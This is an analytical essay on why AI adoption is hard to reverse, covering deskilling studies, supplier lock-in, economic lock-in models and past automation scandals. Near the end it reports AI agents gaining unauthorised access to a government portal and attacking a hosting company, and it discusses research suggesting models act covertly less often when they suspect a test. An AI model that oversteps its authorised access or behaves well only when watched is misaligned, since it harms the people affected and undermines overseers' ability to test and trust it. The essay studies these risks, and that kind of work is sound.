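The Pentagon's experience is good evidence of how hard AI can be to remove. The department needed more than seven months, even though the defence secretary personally ordered the removal and rival suppliers were eager to step in. Replacing one AI model with another was also easier than restoring the older way of working, which would have required enough analysts to go through the imagery and write the briefings themselves. The Treasury's quick switch suggests that the difficulty depends heavily on how far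 an organisation has built a system into its other work.

The case is much weaker evidence of distrust in AI. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that the appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's safety restrictions could compromise military operations. That concern is about whether a supplier will let the military do what it wants, rather than whether the model makes mistakes. Judge Lin found that Claude was "no riskier" to national security than any other AI model whose workings are hidden.

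The Pentagon did not become more reluctant to use AI in general either. It signed contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI, and Michael mainly regretted having depended on a single model. Another official told Vincent that he requires his staff to put their work through AI at least once before bringing it to him.

Having several suppliers makes it easier to leave any one of them, as the State Department found. It would help much less if the department lost confidence in AI models generally, or if the models shared a fault.

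### How common are these reversals?

There is little good evidence on how often organisations reverse their adoption of AI. In 2025 Orgvue, a company that sells workforce-planning software, surveyed more than 1,000 senior decision-makers at medium and large organisations. It reported that 39% had made employees redundant because of AI, and that 55% of those admitted to making wrong decisions about the redundancies. These figures imply that about a fifth of all respondents admitted to such mistakes.

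I would not be the first reader to put little weight on that number.

Orgvue sells software for planning this kind of decision, so it gains if executives believe they have been planning badly. Recruitment firms have a similar interest in such findings because they earn fees when employers rehire. An executive can also regret a redundancy without ever offering the job back.

Rehiring records are better evidence than executives' regrets. Visier, another workforce software company, examined data on 2.4 million employees at 142 companies in 2025 and found that about 5% of laid-off employees later returned to the same employer. The figure covers layoffs for any reason, so it can't show how many of those employers had changed their minds about AI.

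More independent research suggests there has been little to reverse, since most of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed had seen no effect on employment. Both this finding and Orgvue's can be true, because a firm can make some people redundant and hire others, and Orgvue left out small firms. But the research suggests that mass replacement followed by mass rehiring is not yet common.

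The company cases are small as well. Commonwealth Bank restored 45 jobs, and Ford, which employs well over 100,000 people, added its 350 engineers over three years. Unlike the hypothetical benefits office, neither company had handed most of a service to AI and then lost the people who used to run it.

They also acted while they could still find the people they needed. The bank's staff were still there or had only just been told to go, Klarna could hire freelancers for work that many people know how to do, and Ford could recruit from its former employees and its suppliers. Ford had the most trouble, because some of its experts had already left with knowledge that nobody had recorded. A carmaker that tries the same in 2036 will find many of today's veterans retired, and fewer people to replace them if companies have cut junior posts in the meantime.

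## What makes adoption hard to undo, and what keeps a way back open?

Finding experienced people again is only one obstacle to reversing adoption, and removing one obstacle often does nothing about the others. For example, an office that has kept all its skilled staff may still be unable to get its records back from a supplier.

### The money has already gone elsewhere

A sunk cost is money that an organisation has spent and cannot recover. A switching cost is what it would have to spend to change course. Of the two, only the switching cost should affect a decision to go back.

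Suppose the hypothetical benefits office paid 10 million euros for its AI system, and a caseworker costs 40,000 euros a year. The office can't recover the 10 million whatever it does next. Paying 160 new caseworkers through six months of training would cost 3.2 million, and their wages would then add 6.4 million a year.

In practice the 10 million matters too, because the minister who approved it would have to admit that it was wasted. The saved wages are probably the bigger obstacle, because the finance ministry will have cut the office's budget by that amount and some other programme now depends on the money.

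The office could guard against this by putting the first six months of savings, 3.2 million euros, into a reserve until it is clear that the system works. Taxpayers would then wait half a year longer for the benefit. A private firm could do the same at its shareholders' expense.

### Do people lose the skill?

There is little direct evidence that AI causes deskilling. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, found only one study that tested whether doctors perform worse without AI after getting used to it.

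*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to flag polyps during colonoscopies. The centres used the AI on some days and not on others, so the same doctors kept doing part of their work unaided. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 unaided examinations from the three months after.

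Before the doctors started using AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, when they worked without the AI, they found one in 22.4%, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. They had done at least as well before they had it, at 28.4%, though the difference was not statistically significant. A hospital that compared only its AI days with its AI-free days would miss this and conclude that the tool was helping. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some earlier trials may have overstated the benefits of AI for this reason. Likewise, an organisation deciding whether to go back may underrate its old practice if it judges by how its staff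 perform unaided today.

The study has serious limits. It was observational, and the doctors became much busier halfway through. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, who researches clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, argues in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the heavier workload could explain the fall. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination also hardly changed.

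Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a real skill in three months. They may only have changed their habits. That would be easier to reverse, since people can presumably recover a habit of looking carefully faster than they can relearn a lost skill.

A Norwegian trial gives this idea some support. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI and 27.2% after it was removed. Less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% of examinations before, 39.5% with the AI, and 36.3% after. The difference between before and after was not statistically significant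 in either group.

When the Polish doctors worked unaided, they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once the AI is gone. I find this reassuring but not conclusive, because the range of uncertainty for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

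Research on airline pilots suggests that some skills fade faster than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still handle the controls fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the usual displays and recognising when an instrument had failed. If the same holds for office work, a caseworker might remember how to fill in the forms but lose the ability to spot an odd claim, which is the skill most needed when the system is wrong.

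IBM (2026), which sells AI and advice on using it, surveyed 8,800 workers and found that 60% feared AI was eroding their skills. Three-quarters of those said the erosion had already begun. These answers measure anxiety better than ability, since people can overestimate or underestimate their own skills.

To preserve doctors' unaided skills, regular practice without AI probably needs to be combined with monitoring, since the Polish centres already had AI-free days and their unaided detection rates fell anyway. A hospital would track each doctor's unaided results and offer retraining when they slip. This takes specialists' time, and in a hospital where AI really does find more growths, doctors may miss some of them in patients examined on AI-free days.

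### The successors nobody trained

Practice can preserve a skill only in people who have already learned it. The benefits office has 40 caseworkers left and trains no new ones. If a tenth of those remaining leave each year, there will be about 24 after five years.

IBM gives this problem as a reason for hiring more beginners. It plans to triple its entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026, according to its article *The bottom rung returns as AI reshapes entry-level jobs*. Nickle LaMoreaux, its head of human resources, described what would happen in three to five years if IBM stopped hiring beginners: "There's no pipeline; the well simply dries up." *IBM to triple entry-level hiring in US in 2026* (Constantz, 2026) reports that she expects firms that cut junior jobs now to run short of mid-level managers later. They would then have to poach managers from competitors, which usually costs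 more, and outside hires take longer to settle in.

Her reasoning is sound, but IBM's plan is weak evidence of what other firms will do. The company hasn't disclosed how many people it is hiring, so the tripling could start from a small number. Survey results are mixed. Fortune (2026) cites a report by the consultancy Korn Ferry in which 37% of organisations planned to replace early-career roles with AI, while IBM cites a finding by the advisory firm Teneo that 67% of chief executives thought AI was increasing their entry-level headcount.

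IBM isn't preserving the old jobs either. LaMoreaux says AI can do most of what entry-level staff did two or three years ago, so she rewrote the job descriptions. Junior programmers now spend less time on routine code and more with customers, and junior human resources staff step in when a chatbot falls short. This may well produce good managers, but not necessarily people who could write the code or answer all the questions if IBM had to switch its AI off.

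To preserve that ability, firms have to decide which tasks to leave to learners. Matt Beane, a management researcher at the University of California, Santa Barbara, scores each task on how much AI speeds it up and how much a person learns by doing it. Firms then automate the tasks that teach little and protect the ones that teach a lot. Beane has a financial interest in this approach because he founded a company that sells it as a service, but the approach is sensible.

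Training a worker slows the employer's work and takes up senior staff's time, and a rival can then hire the trained worker. Firms therefore have reason to train too few people even without AI. Public money partly solves this problem in medicine. Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme, helps pay hospitals to train new doctors.

### The supplier holds the keys

An organisation with skilled staff can still be stuck with its supplier. Tran lists what an essential service may have to do to leave a cloud provider: rewrite applications for a different interface, transfer large datasets, replace the systems that check users' identities and monitor performance, rebuild any custom-trained models, and retrain staff. The Pentagon's slow move away from Claude shows that even a powerful customer can find it difficult to leave a supplier.

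The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to prepare to stop using any outside digital service that supports a critical or important function. These services can include AI. A firm must document an exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. The plan must identify alternatives and explain how the firm would move the service and its data to another provider or bring them in-house. The contract must also provide a transition period during which the old supplier keeps the service running.

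DORA goes well beyond a right to cancel, and because it binds every firm in the sector, a careful bank isn't at a disadvantage. But a bank can comply by planning to switch AI suppliers, which doesn't help if it has lost confidence in AI itself. A fairly undemanding exercise could also meet the requirement for "sufficient" testing. The firms pay for the plans, the tests and any spare capacity, and presumably pass some of the cost on to customers.

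### People who come to need the new system

Some people will be better off under the AI system and will object to losing it, often with good reason. At the benefits office, they might include claimants who used to wait six weeks for a decision and now wait a day, or who speak a language that none of the caseworkers knew. Blind people already use AI to describe photographs and their surroundings. If regulators lost confidence in the models and ordered them switched off, those users might have nothing comparable to go back to.

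OpenAI faced a milder version of this in August 2025, when it replaced an older model, GPT-4o, with GPT-5 in its ChatGPT app. Some users had grown attached to GPT-4o and protested, even though they had another AI model in its place. Within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers, and it didn't remove it from the app until February 2026, when few people were still choosing it.

An organisation can reduce the resistance by withdrawing a system in stages and keeping it for the people who would suffer most without it. The benefits office might have people decide claims again but keep the AI for translation. It would then be running two systems, and someone would have to judge whether the claimants who rely on translation need it enough to justify the remaining risk. Working out who would be stranded is much easier before adoption than during a withdrawal.

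### When other people's choices close the way back

The obstacles described so far arise inside one organisation or among its users, but adoption elsewhere can add to them. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) uses a simple model to show how.

People arrive one at a time, and each permanently chooses one of two technologies. They are equally likely to naturally prefer either one. Both technologies have increasing returns, meaning each becomes more useful as more people adopt it, perhaps because help is easier to find or more products work with it.

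Take a traditionalist who values the old method 2 units more than the new one, where every adopter of either method adds 0.1 to its value:

- Value of the old method = 2 + 0.1 × (number of people using the old method)
- Value of the new method = 0.1 × (number of people using the new method)

She chooses the new method once 0.1 times its lead is greater than 2, that is, when it is more than 20 adopters ahead. Enthusiasts for the new method likewise choose the old one if it gets more than 20 ahead.

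While neither method is far ahead, each newcomer picks the one they prefer, and the lead moves up or down by one, as if by coin toss. Eventually chance puts one method 21 adopters ahead, which takes 441 arrivals on average in this example. From then on, every newcomer picks that method, whatever their own taste.

In the model, acting early also takes a much smaller subsidy. At a lead of 21, a traditionalist gains only 0.1 by choosing the new method, so a subsidy slightly larger than that would keep her with the old one. After another 100 arrivals, the lead is 121 and she gains 10.1, so the subsidy would have to be about a hundred times as large. Arthur concludes that the winning technology need not be the better one, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not easily dislodge it. Expectations can make this worse, because people who expect the new method to win have a reason to adopt it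 sooner.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that each additional adopter keeps adding value. If adopters together could never add more than 1.5 units, no lead would outweigh the traditionalist's 2, and she would stick with the old method forever. A judge who writes her own judgments is in roughly that position, since she loses little when other judges use AI. A law firm might lose much more if courts began to set deadlines on the assumption that lawyers draft with AI.

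### Are the famous cases of lock-in real?

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that typists and manufacturers got stuck with QWERTY for historical reasons, even though the later Dvorak layout was faster.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed nearly every part of that story. They found the evidence for Dvorak's superiority poor, partly because Dvorak himself was involved in a favourable US Navy study. According to *Battle of the Keys* (2021), a history blog's summary of the dispute, they also pointed out that early typewriter makers trained most typists and could cheaply have taught them a different layout. Around the Second World War, some companies offered to convert typewriters to Dvorak for a very small fee and apparently found few takers. The low uptake is limited evidence, though, because the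 main cost of changing layout was retraining the typist.

Liebowitz and Margolis's more general objection concerns what counts as a mistake. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* distinguishes three situations in which early choices shape later ones. In the first, the result is no worse than the alternative. In the second, people regret the result and would find it costly to change, but could not have known better when they chose. Only in the third could people have made a better choice at the time. The economist Langlois (2009), in *QWERTY in the Long Run*, describes this third outcome as regrettable afterwards and remediable beforehand. Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that such cases are common, since anyone who sees a better option can profit by helping people switch to it.

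I think they are largely right about keyboards, but their objection is less reassuring about AI. An office that adopts an AI system with a fault nobody could have detected falls into their middle category. Economists may not call that an inefficiency, but the office is still stuck with the system. The profit motive helps only if someone can profit from going back. The owner of a better keyboard can subsidise typists to learn it, but nobody owns human casework or jury trials, so no company will pay for their return. Their argument is stronger for insurance, where a company might win customers by promising human claims handlers.

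### Shallow use as a trap, or a safe place to stop

*The partial adoption trap* (Ercole, 2026) models a case where returns depend on how deeply people adopt a technology. A doctor with an AI tool that writes up consultations can just save time on notes, or she can reorganise her clinic around the tool and see more patients. Reorganising works well only if enough colleagues, receptionists and booking systems change too.

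Suppose partial use brings a doctor a benefit of 3 at a cost of 1, a net gain of 2. Full adoption brings a direct benefit of 2 at a cost of 5, plus a share of the wider gains, worth 8 to her, once enough colleagues have joined. She therefore loses 3 if she adopts fully before them and gains 5 if she adopts after. A clinic can settle at either partial use or full adoption, but most starting points lead to partial use.

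Ercole, who wants health services to get the full benefits of AI, calls the shallow level of adoption a trap. For anyone worried about reversibility, it looks more like a safe place to stop, because the clinic still works as it did before and a doctor who loses the tool can go back to typing her notes. Shallow adoption may also explain why so many firms report using AI with so little effect.

In Ercole's model, once enough of a clinic has reorganised to move beyond shallow use, full adoption gets steadily easier as people forget the old routines. It doesn't get harder again even if the clinic slips back, so a failed attempt makes the next one easier. Ercole assumes this rather than demonstrating it, and the model doesn't separately include the effort of rebuilding the old routine. If forgetting does work this way, a hospital that tries AI and then withdraws it may not return to where it started.

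### Could institutions wear away without anyone deciding to give them up?

Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey, law professors at Boston University, think the damage goes deeper than lost skills and expensive contracts. In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), they argue that AI endangers courts, universities and the free press because of how it works. They say these institutions stay legitimate and adapt because the people in them build expertise, argue over decisions and answer for them, and form working relationships. In their view, AI erodes expertise when people hand their thinking over to it, cuts arguments short by supplying an answer, and isolates people who would otherwise have asked each other.

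If they are right, an institution could keep its building, budget and staff and still be unable to take its work back from AI. A university might ban chatbots after ten years and discover that its younger lecturers had never marked an essay unaided. This lack of skill threatens restoration more than job cuts do, because it would not appear on an organisation chart.

Their conclusion that current AI systems are a death sentence for such institutions goes much further than the evidence. The colonoscopy studies conflict on whether even one narrow skill declines for long. The effects also depend on how an institution uses AI. A court could require judges to write their reasons before seeing an AI's suggestion, which would preserve most of the thinking that Hartzog and Silbey value. Their argument is strongest where people use AI casually and without rules.

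*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends the argument from particular institutions to society as a whole. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials who will carry out orders. If AI takes over more of this work, each system has less need to respond to people. The systems can also weaken one another's safeguards. For example, companies that no longer depend on workers could lobby for laws that voters would once have blocked. Even if no AI rebels, people could lose their influence through many small decisions that each looked reasonable, and eventually lack the power to reverse them.

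One reply is that people can keep influence without being needed. Pensioners do little paid work but vote in large numbers, and governments are careful with them. Norway remained a democracy after growing rich on oil, which could have made its government less dependent on taxpayers. But pensioners live in states that still rely on everyone else, and Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. Both examples suggest that good institutions can survive when a state needs the public less in one respect. They are weaker evidence about a state that could run almost everything without its citizens.

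People could also use AI to defend themselves. A trustworthy AI adviser could warn voters that they were losing control and help them organise. This seems a good reply if the advisers are trustworthy, but it can't reassure someone who worries about what happens if AI proves untrustworthy.

### Does slow diffusion leave time to adjust?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, make the most developed case for calm. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish progress in AI methods from the spread of AI through the economy. They argue that this spread takes decades because organisations have to change how they work, and that it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it. They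 expect people to stay in charge, and more and more jobs to consist of directing and checking AI.

The adoption figures so far mostly support the view that people will keep the jobs of directing and checking AI, since most firms still make only shallow use of it. If that view is right, the central premise of gradual disempowerment fails, because firms and governments will still need people.

A group of forecasters including Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that AI was already spreading quickly in fields such as medicine and law. Doctors and lawyers can use a chatbot without waiting for their institution to approve it. This is especially relevant to Hartzog and Silbey's argument, because casual use can weaken expertise well before an organisation formally adopts anything. In a later joint article, Narayanan, Kapoor and several of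 the forecasters agreed that an AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether and when such a system will exist.

Slow diffusion only partly solves the problem of going back. It gives people time to notice trouble and to stop halfway. But 40 years of redesigning factories around electric motors left no way to return to steam. When institutions reorganise themselves around a technology, a slow change can be just as irreversible as a fast one, and possibly more thorough. Gradual disempowerment is also slow by definition. The extra time helps only if institutions use some of it to keep an alternative in working order.

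### What it would cost to keep the alternative

The benefits office could do this in several ways, with very different costs.

In **parallel running**, the old and new systems do the same work for a while, and the office compares the results. If all 200 caseworkers stay for six months after the AI system starts, the office gives up 3.2 million euros in savings. This is a good way to catch early faults, but it preserves the old method only while it lasts. A cheaper and longer-lasting version would leave one region in four to human caseworkers. Fifty people would keep deciding claims, at a cost of 2 million euros a year, and could train others if the rest of the country needed to return to the old method. Claimants might reasonably complain that their treatment depends on where they live.

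Caseworkers could stay in practice by deciding a random tenth of claims without AI. Those 400 claims a week would take 20 people and cost 800,000 euros a year, an eighth of what the office saved in wages. The experience of the Polish hospitals suggests that the office should also track how well those 20 people perform.

As a fallback, the office could keep a reserve of 100 former caseworkers and call each of them in for two weeks a year to work with the system switched off. Their pay would come to about 150,000 euros a year, plus whatever it took to keep them on the list. The former caseworkers and the 40 remaining staff could together decide 2,800 of the 4,000 claims that arrive each week, for as long as the former caseworkers could leave their other jobs. The drills are essential because without them the office would know little about who would turn up or whether the old forms still work.

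Taxpayers would pay for all of this at a public office, and the sums are modest compared with the savings. Private firms have less reason to do it, just as Swedish shops had little reason to keep taking cash. A rule that binds the whole sector, as DORA does, spreads the cost. Regulators could also make suppliers contribute, for instance by requiring them to help customers leave at no extra charge, although suppliers would probably recover some of that cost through higher prices.

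The reserve is by far the cheapest of the three because it relies on skills that the office paid for years ago. Its cost will rise as former caseworkers forget, move away and retire. After 10 or 15 years, the office would have to start training new people to do work that, on most days, people no longer do.

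## Would institutions discover in time that an AI system cannot be trusted?

Even an institution that has kept its staff, records and fallback will go on using a bad system until someone discovers the problem. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that this discovery tends to come too late. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that by the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow".

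Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 manufacturers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. Today the pollution is obvious, but so much else depends on cars that changing them is slow and expensive. *The Social Control of Technology* therefore recommends decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo its effects at little expense.

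Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that this advice is hard to follow if Collingridge is right about our ignorance. Monitoring costs money, and someone who cannot foresee the harm can't tell what to monitor or how much to spend on it. Croy answers that we are rarely so ignorant, because people can predict some of the harms of most technologies with some confidence. That seems right for much ordinary use of AI. Staff at a benefits office can't foresee every fault in their system, but they know it could wrongly refuse claims and can check whether it does.

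The dilemma also assumes that a whole society either knows something or doesn't. In the cases below, some people knew about the fault years before their institution admitted it.

### Horizon, Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

None of these systems was modern AI. Horizon was accounting software, and Robodebt's core calculation was simple division. The Dutch tax authority used something closer to modern AI, a statistical model that learned from past cases, but it only selected claims for officials to check.

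| | Horizon (Britain) | Robodebt (Australia) | Childcare benefits (Netherlands) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | September 1999 | July 2015 | 2013 (risk model) |
| First credible warning inside government or the operator | By November 2000 | December 2014 | March 2017 |
| Official admission | December 2019 | November 2019 | 2019 |
| Delay from warning to admission | 19 years | Almost 5 years | 2 to 3 years |
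| Main reason for dismissing warnings | Doubt would have undermined prosecutions | The budget relied on the savings | Officials and courts read the law strictly and suspected fraud |

Horizon kept the accounts of Britain's post office branches. Subpostmasters, who run most of these branches, had to make good any shortfall it showed. Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some employees of Fujitsu, the supplier, knew before the roll-out that Horizon could show losses that had never happened. Subpostmasters began complaining almost at once, but the Post Office used Horizon's figures to prosecute people until 2013. Around 1,000 people were wrongfully prosecuted based on the system, according to Lloyd, in *Post Office scandal*, and some went to prison.

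Each subpostmaster could see only one branch. According to Computer Weekly, those who reported unexplained losses were told that nobody else had the problem. One, named Kelly, says Fujitsu told him it had reproduced his bug and would not warn the others. Alan Bates, who later led the subpostmasters' court case, contacted the magazine in 2004, but it did not publish their stories until 2009. Few subpostmasters had the expert knowledge of computing or accounting that they would have needed to prove a fault.

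The Post Office's reasoning was circular. The Court of Appeal's *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021) describes an internal report from August 2010 that treated the record of prosecutions as support for Horizon's reliability, although those prosecutions had relied on Horizon. The report also advised against an independent review, on the grounds that the Post Office would have to disclose it in court and that any sign of doubt would halt prosecutions and raise questions about people already in prison. Each conviction therefore made it harder for the Post Office to admit the fault.

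Courts did not correct this, partly because English law presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. Fujitsu's error logs contained such evidence, but the Court of Appeal knew of no case in which the Post Office had disclosed them before the subpostmasters sued.

The Post Office settled that case for £57.75 million in December 2019 and, as the Law Gazette reports, admitted that it "got things wrong". In its statement, Post Office (2019), it stressed that the judge had found the current version robust compared with similar systems. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry has since heard evidence that casts some doubt on this. The Post Office did not withdraw Horizon after admitting the fault, and every branch was still using a version of it in 2025.

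It is also unclear what the Post Office could safely have gone back to. Some branches used an earlier program, Capture, between 1992 and 2000. According to Lloyd, a 2024 report found that Capture was probably faulty too, and the government has now ordered an investigation into other pre-Horizon software.

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid benefits. It took a person's income for the year from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and properly claimed benefits. Averaging would make it look as though she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including when she was out of work, so the government could demand money she didn't owe. She would then have to disprove the debt, perhaps with payslips from years before.

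Anyone could have found this fault by doing the sums by hand. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that lawyers in the social services department had warned in December 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be lawful. The proposal that ministers approved in 2015 did not mention the averaging or the need to change the law. From March 2017 a member of the appeals tribunal, Terry Carney, repeatedly ruled that such debts were unlawful. The department neither appealed nor changed the scheme. The tribunal did not publish those rulings, so most other people with the same kind of debt never heard of them.

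The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, when it also conceded a test case. It later agreed to refund A$721 million.

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of abusing childcare benefits. A parent who had failed to pay a small part of the childcare fees could have to repay a whole year's benefit. The authority's risk model, described in Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of higher risk. An official who checked a flagged claim did not learn why the model had flagged it.

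In March 2017 one of the authority's legal advisers, Sandra Palmen, wrote in a memo that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. Her managers set the memo aside, and parliament did not see it until 2020. The national ombudsman reached a similar conclusion in August 2017. The authority could point to court rulings in its favour, since the highest administrative court did not abandon its strict reading of the law until October 2019. By then the government had begun to admit the injustice, and it resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

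The model was only part of the problem. Officials chose to treat whole groups of parents as suspects, and the strict repayment rule turned minor mistakes into large debts, so handing the model's work back to those officials would not have helped much.

All these faults brought in money for the institutions. Subpostmasters covered losses that did not exist, and benefit claimants repaid money they had been entitled to keep. If Horizon had shown false surpluses and paid them out to subpostmasters, the Post Office would probably have investigated within months. The institutions also already suspected these people of dishonesty, which made their complaints easy to dismiss.

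Discovering that a modern AI system can't be trusted could take more or less time than it did in these cases. Journalists and judges are now more willing to believe that a computer is wrong, partly because of these scandals. But the old systems were in some ways easier to investigate. Fujitsu had a complete record of every keystroke in a branch, and anyone could redo Robodebt's calculation. With a large AI model, even the developer often can't say why it reached a particular decision.

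### Will the people checking the system notice?

Many institutions plan to catch an AI system's mistakes by having a person review its output. Such review works less well when people rely too much on automated advice, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans for signs of cancer. Each scan came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI had produced, but the researchers had chosen the ratings and made some of them wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggested rating was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%.

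The radiologists may have taken less care than usual because they knew that no patient depended on their answers. Even so, the fall among experts is large enough to worry a hospital that relies on them to catch errors. A reviewer who follows a wrong suggestion also makes the fault harder to discover later, because the records will show that a qualified person agreed.

Radiologists could record their own rating first, like the judges who write their reasons before seeing an AI's suggestion. But the hospital would lose the time the AI was supposed to save, so it could probably do this only for a sample of cases.

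### How quickly people noticed AI agents in 2026

An incident in 2026 gives some idea of how long it can take to notice that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, have done something nobody authorised. In June, agents gained access to the Australian government's online portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The access was discovered in August, but the government learned of it only in September.

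The other incident came to light much faster. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and it later paused some of its training.

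Days or months are much better than 19 years. But a break-in is easier to recognise than a wrong decision about a benefit claim, because nobody at Hugging Face had to judge whether the agents were entitled to be there. Hugging Face also had technical staff and no reason to defend OpenAI's system. The subpostmasters had little expertise, and the organisation investigating their complaints would have had to admit the fault itself.

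The short delays also come from a biased sample, which leaves out the 2026 incidents that will take longest to discover because nobody has noticed them yet.

### Hanson's case for waiting

In *Why not wait on AI risk?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) expects people to deal with most problems as they appear. He thinks the most likely future is one where many competing suppliers sell AI systems of similar ability, and the systems improve gradually. In that future, if a taxi firm's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm would quickly notice and replace it.

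Hanson accepts that an AI running a whole company or army could do a lot of damage before its owners cut off its resources. But owners already face that danger from human managers, and he thinks existing safeguards mostly work. Where a failure might hurt bystanders, as with a self-driving car, he would rely on liability insurance.

Waiting also has advantages. People have usually learned to control a technology by studying working examples in detail, and money saved now will pay for more research later. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview by AI Impacts, Hanson compared early work on AI safety to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war.

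He allowed one exception. If a powerful AI appeared suddenly, in one place, and nobody could influence it afterwards, people would have to act before it arrived. He thought this unlikely because most innovation consists of many small steps. For example, even the most cited papers in a field account for only a small share of its citations.

Part of Hanson's argument in that interview was that human-level AI was at least a century away, which looks much less likely after the progress since 2019. He also said that it makes sense to build up a field of research just before you need it, and that useful work starts from concrete designs. Companies and governments now have concrete systems to study, including agents that have broken into a real company, so by his own reasoning this may be the time to do that research.

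The taxi example also depends on who suffers from the mistake. Stranded passengers complain and call another firm, so the owner loses money. Commenters on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critical reply to a later post by Hanson, argued at length about how well this works. One pointed out that businesses track their revenue closely and would soon investigate if customers left. Another answered that ordinary software is still full of bugs, because switching is often costly, rival products are few, and companies struggle to trace lost revenue to a particular fault. Companies mainly catch the bugs that stop people from paying or signing up.

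The scandals support the second commenter. Benefit claimants can't switch to another provider, and a subpostmaster could leave only by giving up the business. Hanson's mechanism should work well for a taxi firm or an online shop, but poorly for a tax authority, a court or a prison.

### Systems that behave well when someone is watching

A more serious objection is that an AI might behave well only while it appears to be under test. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes Hanson's summary of this worry, in which a system hides its intentions from its owners until it is too powerful to stop. Hanson finds the scenario far-fetched. He expects the change to an economy run largely by AI to take about a decade, which he thinks is plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal such problems.

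Even an unintelligent system can behave better during a test than in normal use. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution mainly during the test. The cars had been on sale for about five years by 2014, when researchers published measurements showing higher emissions on ordinary roads. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015. Its engineers had written the software to cheat, but an AI model might learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

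Some evidence suggests that current models behave differently when they recognise a test. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI models not to act covertly, such as by withholding relevant information from users. In one model, covert actions fell from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. But the trained models also remarked more often that they might be in a test, and further experiments showed that a model acted covertly less often when it believed it was being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

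This is weaker than evidence of a plan to deceive. The researchers built the test situations to provoke bad behaviour, and a model can recognise an artificial situation without having any long-term aim. The result even supports Hanson's view a little, since the models wrote out their suspicions where researchers could read them, which gave a warning before any disaster. Later models may not write such suspicions down, so it would be unwise to count on this warning sign.

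### What a benefits office could expect to catch

Hanson's argument is strongest where failures are visible and gradual. If the system at the hypothetical benefits office slowly gets worse at reading payslips, appeals will rise over several months and someone will probably look into it. The argument is weaker if the fault is hidden, and weakest if the harm is done before anyone can respond.

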